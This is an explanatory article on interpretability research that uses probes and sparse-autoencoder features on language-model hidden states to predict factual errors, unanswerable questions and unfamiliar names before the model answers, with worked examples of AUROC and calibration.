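# Hidden-state signals that predict a language model's own errors before it answers

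## What does it mean for a model to signal an error before it answers?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from everything before it. Its answers to factual questions are often right but sometimes fluent and false. Researchers call a false or unsupported answer a hallucination or confabulation. Between the end of the question and the first word of the answer, the model computes a large set of numbers called hidden states or activations. Research going back at least to 2022 has found that these numbers contain a pre-answer signal, meaning information about whether the coming answer will be right.

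Here, a "signal" is a statistical pattern in the model's hidden states. Someone with access to those states can fit a small classifier that guesses, better than chance, whether the model is about to be wrong. The model does not issue a warning, and its answer may look perfectly confident. Because the method needs access to hidden states, most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters. The findings may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026.

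### One question, step by step

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) pairs the question "When was the player LeBron James born?" with the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words usually make one token each, while names often break up: GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. For token i at layer ℓ:

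h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention(ℓ, i) + MLP(ℓ, i)

The vector h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ, so a 48-layer model that processes a ten-token question produces 480 hidden states before it writes anything. A token's residual stream is the running total passed from layer to layer.

After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) and selects one as the first answer token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the computation to select the next one.

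A token can attend to the tokens before it but not to those after it, so what a hidden state can reflect depends on its position in the sequence.

| Reading position | In the example | What the hidden state can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name | "James" | The person, and the words before the name, but not yet "born" |
| Last prompt token | The question mark, or in a chat model the marker after it that opens the model's turn | The whole question |
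| Answer tokens | "1984" in "LeBron James was born in 1984" | The question and the answer so far |
| Token just after the answer | Often a line break | The question and the complete answer |

A pre-answer signal, in the strict sense, has to come from the name or the last prompt token. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) took the earliest reading possible: they fed the model only "This document describes" and a name, and read the hidden states at the end of the name. Readings during or after the answer detect errors that the model has already written. They also require locating the answer, since a model may put "1984" inside a long sentence. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a separate algorithm to extract the short answer, so that a probe can read exactly those tokens. The position after the answer matters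 mostly for confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) finds that the certainty Google's Gemma 3 27B later reports can be traced to the line break after its answer, around layers 21 to 25.

### How a fact reaches the answer

These vectors can hold a clue about a coming error partly because of how a model retrieves a fact stored in its weights, a process called factual recall. In the standard account, early layers add information associated with a name to the hidden state at the end of that name. Attention in the middle layers carries information from there to the last token. Upper layers then extract the requested attribute, here a birth date.

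The account goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 factual prompts each. The researchers applied the model's final conversion into words to a name's hidden state at intermediate layers and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J gave "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". By the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens at the end of a name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Early MLPs added most of this information. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

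They then blocked attention from the last token to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state what the question is about, lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So the last token draws on "born" before it draws on "James". In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token already had the eventual answer as its top word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's hidden state, so the attention step selects it from among many candidates.

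*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same stages in LLaMA-3-8B, found by disturbing hidden states at the name and at the last token, and by blocking attention between them. It describes carrying information to the last token and extracting the answer as separate steps, whereas Geva and colleagues saw upper attention heads do both at once. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar route in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where early attention heads merge the pieces of a name into its last token.

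The details vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that GPT and LLaMA models enrich the name mainly through early MLPs, whereas models built on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on the earliest attention layers. The main examples in that paper have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Geva and colleagues also kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall.

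A coming error might be detectable in the hidden state at the name. If the weights hold little information about that name, the enrichment step has little to add, so the hidden state at "Brown" in "Wilson Brown" should differ from the one at "James" well before the model answers. Gottesman and Geva built their method on this idea.

### Building a probe

To turn such differences into a prediction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a score for some property, in this case whether the model's answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a very simple method in *No Answer Needed*. They asked six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters thousands of questions each, including about 16,000 of the form "What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born?" For every question, they stored the hidden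 state at the question's final token, let the model answer with random sampling turned off, and compared its answer with the known one. Each question gave them a hidden-state vector h and a label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

The label depends on both the model and the question. Two models may answer the same question differently, so each needs its own labels and its own probe.

With the labelled vectors in hand there are two common ways to proceed. The one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose is to average the vectors of the right answers (μ₁), average those of the wrong answers (μ₀), and take the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀. This is a direction in the space of hidden states that points from "wrong" towards "right". The score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

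score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Once the hidden states are stored, fitting the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

The other way is logistic regression, which estimates a probability directly:

p(right) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

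Whichever method they use, researchers must test the probe on questions it has not seen. When hidden states have more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 444 programming tasks and vectors of 2,560 entries, so it fits every step, including the rescaling of the vectors, on the training portion alone. Gottesman and Geva, who studied 3,472 named entities, also let no name appear in both the training and the test set, so that a probe could not score well by memorising names. Researchers can also train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real one scores.

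The labels that mark a model's answers as right or wrong can themselves be wrong. Exact text matching, for example, rejects "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give this example in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, and use another language model as judge to handle such cases. Ferrando and colleagues accepted approximate text matches and labelled names rather than answers. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Discarding these names separates the two groups more cleanly, but it also makes the task easier than the one a deployed model would face.

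### Ranking well and being calibrated

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three right answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The scores 0.9 and 0.7 are higher than both wrong answers' scores, so four pairs are in the correct order. The score 0.4 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.6, which adds one more. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the correct order, which is five out of six, or about 0.83.

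*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that confidence signals of various kinds mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. These scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In the code study, a classifier that used only the length of the prompt reached 0.657, so a probe on hidden states should be judged by how much it improves on that score.

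AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is a separate property that depends on their values. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 should be right. Imagine a second probe that gives the same three right answers 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but its average score is 0.97 while only 60% of the answers are right. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities would trust both wrong answers almost completely. A probe that gave all five answers 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, since three in five are right, but its scores would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

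The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The probe with the near-perfect scores has all five answers in a single group, so its ECE is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. Papers often report both ECE and AUROC. For the confidence that Gemma 3 27B states in words, Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the stated confidence is fairly well calibrated overall but only moderately useful for picking out the false answers.

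Poor calibration is easier to fix than a poor ranking. A formula that rescales all the scores while preserving their order can fix calibration, but it leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The difference-of-means score is not a probability, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues judge it by AUROC alone.

### Decodable information and used information

If a probe predicts errors from a hidden state, the state contains information about errors, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the main reasons. Later layers may not use what the probe found. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies errors. For example, a probe that learned to recognise rare names would predict errors if rare names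 happened to produce more of them.

Testing whether the model uses the signal requires an intervention. Researchers can add the probe's direction w to the hidden state h during processing, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can also remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which makes the probe's output the same for every input, and check whether the model's answers change.

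*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose hidden states predicted whether its answers would be correct, although steering along the directions recovered from them did not reliably improve those answers. The model had 3 million parameters and was trained on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine six numbers to reach a target. By the end of the model's working, linear probes on its hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then compared attention-head settings on 256 test problems, each run with and without steering. The most successful settings corrected 5 wrong answers but made 3 or 4 right answers wrong. Steering all 22 attention heads along the probe directions corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. These results show that a signal can predict errors without giving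 a reliable way to fix them, but a model this small, trained on one puzzle, is weak evidence about factual questions in large models.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration. When a model output the wrong one of several candidate values, a linear probe could still recover the correct value from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time.

Failed interventions also need careful interpretation, because a model may hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy may then change little. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that removing the directions associated with correctness flipped only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% on easier problems. The probe used in that test was weak, with 66% accuracy compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Intervening on single attention heads instead of the whole hidden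 state flipped up to 63.3% of predictions in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Decodability is enough for a warning, because a score that predicts errors is useful whether or not the model uses the same information. Claims about why a model answers, declines or makes something up also need causal evidence, which exists in some cases. For example, Ferrando and colleagues made a model decline a question about a famous player by steering it along a direction that marks unfamiliar names.

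## Can a model's success be predicted from the question alone?

A model's success on factual questions can be predicted moderately well from the question alone. In each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to find a single direction in the hidden states that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. On new trivia questions, its AUROC is 0.73 to 0.83. It also works on questions about cities and birth years, which were not used to find it. However, predictions of this kind get worse when the task changes, and are sometimes worse than chance. On trivia, a classifier that sees only the wording of the question usually beats the one that reads hidden states.

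### Training a model to predict "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early, large test of the idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using the company's own models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They defined P(IK), for "probability that I know", as the chance that a model answers a question correctly when it draws its answer at random from its output probabilities.

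To estimate that chance, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For a predicted probability p, the training loss over those copies is

loss(p) = −20·log p − 10·log(1 − p)

and it is smallest at p = 20/30. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of right answers, although each single label is a plain yes or no.

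The P(IK) score comes from a value head, a small extra output that turns a hidden state into one number. The researchers trained the head only at the last prompt token and read the score there too. Training adjusted all of the model's weights along with the head, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can learn to predict about itself than about what its hidden states contained before training.

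On unseen questions from TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864, and its scores were well calibrated. The table gives the AUROC on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on four tasks together.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, stories, arithmetic and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
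| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems (GSM8K), never in training | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training only on trivia generalized to every other task to some degree, and more so in larger models. The ranking of questions transferred better than the probabilities did. This was clearest on arithmetic, where the AUROC was 0.928 but the Brier score was 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low probability of success.

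P(IK) also changed with the contents of the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" the 52-billion-parameter model gave a score of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the score to 78%, although no training example had included source text. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones. For word problems, the score rose as the prompt included more of a correct worked solution. A hint from a different problem lowered it, which shows that extra text does not always raise the score. However, hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it somewhat.

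A model can have a high P(IK) for a question without knowing the answer in the ordinary sense. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

Another test checked whether the score depended on the model or only on the question. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, A's average score was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was higher than the other's on the questions that only it answered correctly, but by only 0.05 to 0.07.

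These results come from Anthropic's 2022 base models, which had not been further trained to act as chat assistants. Kadavath and colleagues warned that models with such training would be less well calibrated. Later work on open models has mostly read the hidden states without changing the weights.

### Questions that the text cannot answer

When the supplied text doesn't contain the answer to a question, the only correct response is to decline. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-following models, Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), paragraphs and questions from three reading-comprehension datasets. Some of the paragraphs did not contain the answer. For questions drawn from Google searches, the researchers made these cases hard by choosing the paragraph in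 the source article that was closest in meaning to the question without answering it.

With an ordinary prompt, the models often made something up. The study measured how well they flagged unanswerable questions using F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged; 100 is perfect. Scores ranged from 6 to 46 with the ordinary prompt, and rose to 54–92 when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable.

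The researchers then trained a logistic-regression probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples from each collection. Its input was the last-layer hidden state at the first generated token, which they treat as the model's state after reading the question and before writing the answer. With the ordinary prompt, the probe scored between 75 and 90. On the Google questions, Flan-UL2's own behaviour scored 13.8 and the probe scored 87.3. A probe on the model's initial word vectors, which carry no context, scored 42.2, so most of the signal came from processing the question together with the paragraph. Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt barely changed the probe's score in most cases, so the hint seems to have mainly changed how the models used the information in their hidden states.

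There is also some causal evidence. When the researchers erased the information about answerability from Flan-UL2's hidden state at the first generation step, the model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0, one of the three collections, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The erasure also slightly hurt performance on answerable questions, where the share of exactly right answers fell from 87.1% to 82.0%. Still, the model appears to have been using this information, though not enough of it.

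Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that Meta released in 2024, shows a similar gap. The 2026 forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a linear probe at layer 15 tells answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

One reason to discount these high scores is that whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question doesn't depend on the model, so a careful reader could label it without running one. Predicting that a particular model will get a birth year wrong is harder, because the label depends on what that model learned in training.

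### One model on fifteen kinds of task

The broadest study is by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. They had Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, respond to prompts from more than 700 datasets in 15 categories, including question answering, summarisation, translation and dialogue. A small network then read the hidden state h of the last prompt token and predicted whether the response would contain a hallucination:

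output = D( U(h) × SiLU(G(h)) )

Here U, G and D are linear layers, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes or damps values. The network can therefore detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. Its average accuracy over the 15 categories was 84.3%.

How meaningful that figure is depends on the labels. A summary or a translation has no single right answer, so the researchers relied on three automatic measures. ROUGE-L measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference answer. A natural language inference model classifies whether the response follows from the reference or the source. QuestEval compares the response with the source and the reference using questions and answers. The researchers labeled a response faithful only if the inference model classified it as following and both other scores were above their medians, and hallucinated only if the model classified it as not following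 and both other scores were below their medians. They excluded responses on which the measures disagreed.

The task is easier because the test leaves out summaries that score high on overlap but fail the inference check. A summary that copies most of the reference but reverses one fact would tend to be left out for this reason. A deployed system has to deal with such cases, and its accuracy would probably be lower than 84.3%. No person checked the labels.

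Accuracy varied by task, from 74.2% for dialogue and 76.9% for translation to 96.0% for converting numbers between forms. Asking Llama 2 whether it could respond accurately was nearly useless, because it almost always said yes. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the prompt, did much better on some tasks, reaching 92.1% for turning structured data into text, but no better than guessing on others, such as translation (50.4%). The hidden state can therefore add little on some tasks.

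Ji and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state shows that a prompt lies outside the training data. They asked Llama 2 for more details on BBC headlines from 2020, which its training data very probably included, and from 2024, after its release. They matched the two sets for length and meaning. The classifier told them apart with 80.2% accuracy and an F1 of 80.3. This result is about familiarity, since the test did not check whether the responses were true. It may not be purely about familiarity, because the classifier could have learned signs of the date in the 2024 headlines.

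The results do not carry over well from task to task:

| Training task | Test task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Question answering, new datasets | 73.3% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.1% |
| Translation | Translation, new datasets | 73.8% |
| Translation | Question answering | 37.5% |

The last figure is worse than chance, so the hidden-state pattern that separated good translations from bad ones was misleading for questions. The classifier did better within question answering, reaching 78.8% on a separate set of annotated hallucinations. A warning system of this kind would therefore need training examples from the task it will monitor.

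The researchers also tried to predict Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B. Prediction accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%, and the largest drop among the four tasks they compared was under four points, on translation. Much of the information the classifier used must therefore be available to any competent reader of the prompt, which fits the small gap that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models.

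The classifier wrongly predicted a faithful response to "What is the term for tough, flexible connective tissue that contains the protein collagen?" Llama 2 answered "ligaments", but the reference answer was "cartilage". The researchers found that unfamiliar names and terms, such as "amniotes", weighed most in the classifier's predictions, and this question contains none.

### One direction learned from trivia

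*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, revised March 2026) uses a stricter setup. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, uses a single direction in one layer as the probe, and takes all its training questions from TriviaQA. The researchers then tested the direction on questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic gold medals.

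They compared it with an "assessor", a classifier that receives a numerical summary of the question's text and no hidden states from the model under test. They trained the assessor on the same trivia questions. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of the hidden-state direction, then that of the assessor. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Best layer | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals |
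|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
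| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.57 |

On trivia, the assessor outperforms the hidden-state signals for five of the six models. A stronger version built from decision trees does so for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. Reading the hidden states would be unnecessary if the only aim were to flag trivia questions a model is likely to get wrong and plenty of labelled trivia were available.

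The result reverses on new kinds of question, where the direction beats the assessor in 17 of 18 comparisons. The assessor probably learns which trivia topics the model tends to get wrong, which helps little with a list of cities. The direction seems to pick up something less tied to topic. This transfer is better evidence for a general signal than a high score on trivia would be, though results on the medal questions show how uneven the signal is.

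The useful layer is about halfway up in three of the smaller models and higher in the others, almost at the top in the 70-billion-parameter one. Choosing the best layer separately for each test set improved prediction only slightly on cities and medals, so the layer chosen on trivia was good enough.

The ranking carries over to new questions, but the cut-off often does not. On city questions, the direction in Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but its yes-or-no predictions had an accuracy of only 0.50 with a cut-off set on trivia. Learning both the direction and the cut-off from city questions gave an accuracy of 0.77. Using such a score to decide, for instance, which questions to send to a search engine therefore requires some labelled questions of the same kind to set the cut-off.

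Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also learned separate directions from the smaller question sets. These were mostly orthogonal, so a question's score along one direction barely predicts its score along another. The directions for cities and birth years were an exception. This result seems hard to reconcile with the idea that models have one built-in axis from "wrong" to "right". The researchers conclude that some of the directions reflect cues specific to one question set, and that trivia works best as training material because its variety leaves fewer such cues to exploit. Llama 3.3 70B had the most consistent directions across question sets. It was the only model of its size in the study, so this is weak evidence for an effect of scale, although Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same trend within one family of models.

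Sometimes a model wrote "I don't know" although the prompt demanded an answer in a fixed format. These cases scored at the far negative end of the direction, below the questions that the model tried and got wrong. The researchers therefore suggest that the direction measures something like confidence, and that a model declines only when its confidence is very low. Part of the effect may come from the training labels, which counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. That would explain why these replies score low, but it less easily explains why they score lower than other wrong answers.

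Individual cases from Mistral 7B fit the confidence reading. The highest-scoring right answers were about very famous people, such as Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The actor Jim Carter's birth year was among the lowest-scoring right answers. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was also about a well-known person, A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

On mathematics the direction did well for plain sums and close to nothing for GSM8K word problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60.

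### Multiple-choice errors that a probe did not foresee

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, report a negative result that seems to conflict with the positive ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32. The model wrote an explanation before its answer, and the probes had to predict the final answer from the prompt alone.

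The researchers used conformal prediction, a method that sets a confidence threshold on held-out data. They looked for the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right. Below it, the probe makes no prediction and the model runs as usual. Each task therefore has two results, how often the probe makes a prediction and how often those predictions are right.

On two collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes made predictions in 15% and 44% of cases, and predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would abstain. For refusals of harmful requests, they made predictions in 83% of cases. They sometimes predicted that an answer would break a required format, and on about 4% of questions they predicted that the model would be unsure of its answer. Probes on larger models in the Llama 3 family did better than probes on smaller ones.

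In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the probes failed on one target, which was whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Their accuracy was consistently close to random. The researchers argue that a linear probe can use only what the hidden states already encode well, and that a model would need knowledge it lacks to recognize its own errors.

The negative result cannot hold as a general rule, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia from the same model, with an equally simple probe only four layers lower. The difference more likely comes from the questions. A model fails a birth-year question about an obscure person because its weights hold little about that person, and the hidden state can reflect this before the answer begins. The multiple-choice collections in the negative test lean towards common sense, physical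 intuition and medical examinations, where the model may be familiar with the terms but combine them wrongly. Answer options also add noise, since a model can pick the right one by chance. And because the model wrote an explanation first, some errors may have arisen only during the writing, which would also fit the near-random results on word problems.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the hidden states contained some information about errors even here. Besides probes that predicted whether the model would be right, Ashok and May trained probes to predict which option it would choose. Across 27 text-classification datasets, they used the probe's prediction in place of the model's full explanation whenever the probe was confident. This reduced computation by 65% on average, while accuracy never fell by more than 1.4% and rose on several datasets. They attributed the gains to the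 model being more likely to be wrong when the probe failed to predict its choice.

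## Does the model register whether it recognises a name?

The classifier that Ji and colleagues built for Llama 2 gave the most weight to unfamiliar names and terms. Other researchers have studied names directly in open models of about 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They found that the hidden state at the end of a name separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones well, and in some tests almost perfectly. It also gives a rough estimate of how many facts the model can recall about the person or thing. However, models often recognise a name without knowing the fact asked for, and it is unclear how much they rely on this signal when they answer or decline.

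### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), predicts what share of questions about a person or thing a model will answer correctly. It needs no question, only a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon". The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states are often distorted in ways unrelated to the name.

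In a model with L layers, the researchers took the hidden state of the name's last token at three neighbouring layers around ¾L, which means layers 23 to 25 in a 32-layer model. They rescaled every entry to lie between 0 and 1 across the names in the data and averaged the three vectors into one, z. The prediction is

score = σ(θ·z)

where θ holds the learned weights and σ is the same function as in logistic regression. The training target is a share, not a yes-or-no label. For George Washington and Pythia 12B, an open research model, the target was 0.67, because the model answered about two thirds of 12 questions about him correctly. Training minimises the squared gap between score and share.

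Across six models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2023, the scores for unseen names had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions answered correctly. Squaring those correlations shows that the scores account for between a third and a half of the variation in question accuracy between names. The researchers also had Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B write short biographies, and the scores had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of correct claims in them.

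Fame could also explain the probe's predictions. Gottesman and Geva measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views, which correlated at most 0.32 with question accuracy and 0.37 with the accuracy of biographies. Raw page views are a weak measure because a few names have enormous counts. When the researchers used a capped logarithm of the views instead, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe, KEEN. KEEN did better in every other setting, so it seems to pick up more than fame, but its advantage over a good popularity measure is smaller than the comparison with raw page views suggests.

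The researchers then tested whether the score changes when the model's knowledge changes. They trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and left the probe unchanged. On average, the share of right answers about the subject rose by 0.16 and the score rose by 0.18.

The same training made the model worse at questions about other names, while their scores stayed roughly constant. For 85 such names, the average share of right answers fell from 0.50 to 0.24. When the researchers copied the name's hidden states from layers 20 to 23 into layer 30, skipping most of the upper layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The information about these names was apparently still in the middle layers, but the retrained upper layers had stopped producing it. The test was generous, because it counted a question as right if copying from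 any one of the four layers gave the right answer. Even so, the result suggests that the method can miss failures that arise after the layers it reads.

KEEN also gives only one score per name. It might predict that a model gets 55% of facts about Napoleon right, without showing whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Features that fire on known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for the recognition signal in a different way, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, from ordinary text and without labels, to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

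x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and aⱼ is the activation of feature j, which is zero for most features on any given token. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. Google has released such autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, so the researchers could search existing features for any that respond to known or unknown names.

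They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and sorted them by whether the model could complete facts about them. Then they gave every feature two scores:

s(known) = share of known names it fires on − share of unknown names it fires on

s(unknown) = share of unknown names it fires on − share of known names it fires on

A feature that fires on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would have a "known" score of 0.7. The researchers calculated the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs and kept the lowest of the four, so a feature that works only for cities gets a low score. They also dropped features that fire on more than 2% of random text. From the remaining features, they chose the one with the highest "known" score as the known-name feature, and they chose the unknown-name feature the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, which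 has 26 layers, the two features are in layers 13 and 15.

The unknown-name feature fired on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), and the known-name feature fired on the real versions. Rare word fragments can't fully explain this, because "20 Angry Men" consists of common words. The features also don't seem to track how predictable the text is, even though famous titles are easy to complete. In three models, the correlation between the features' activations and the probability of the token they fired on never exceeded 0.07.

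As a further check, the researchers ran the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The table shows how often each feature fired.

| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The pattern is in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature failed to activate on almost half the new songs. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. New songs also often reuse old titles.

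Two later studies confirm that such features separate known from unknown names with moderate accuracy. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 held-out names and found AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name one. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper, repeated the search for such features on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best single feature reached 0.81 and an ordinary probe on the hidden states reached 0.89, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. An autoencoder therefore offers no clear gain in accuracy over a probe, but it lets researchers read what a feature responds to and intervene on it.

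### Steering with the features

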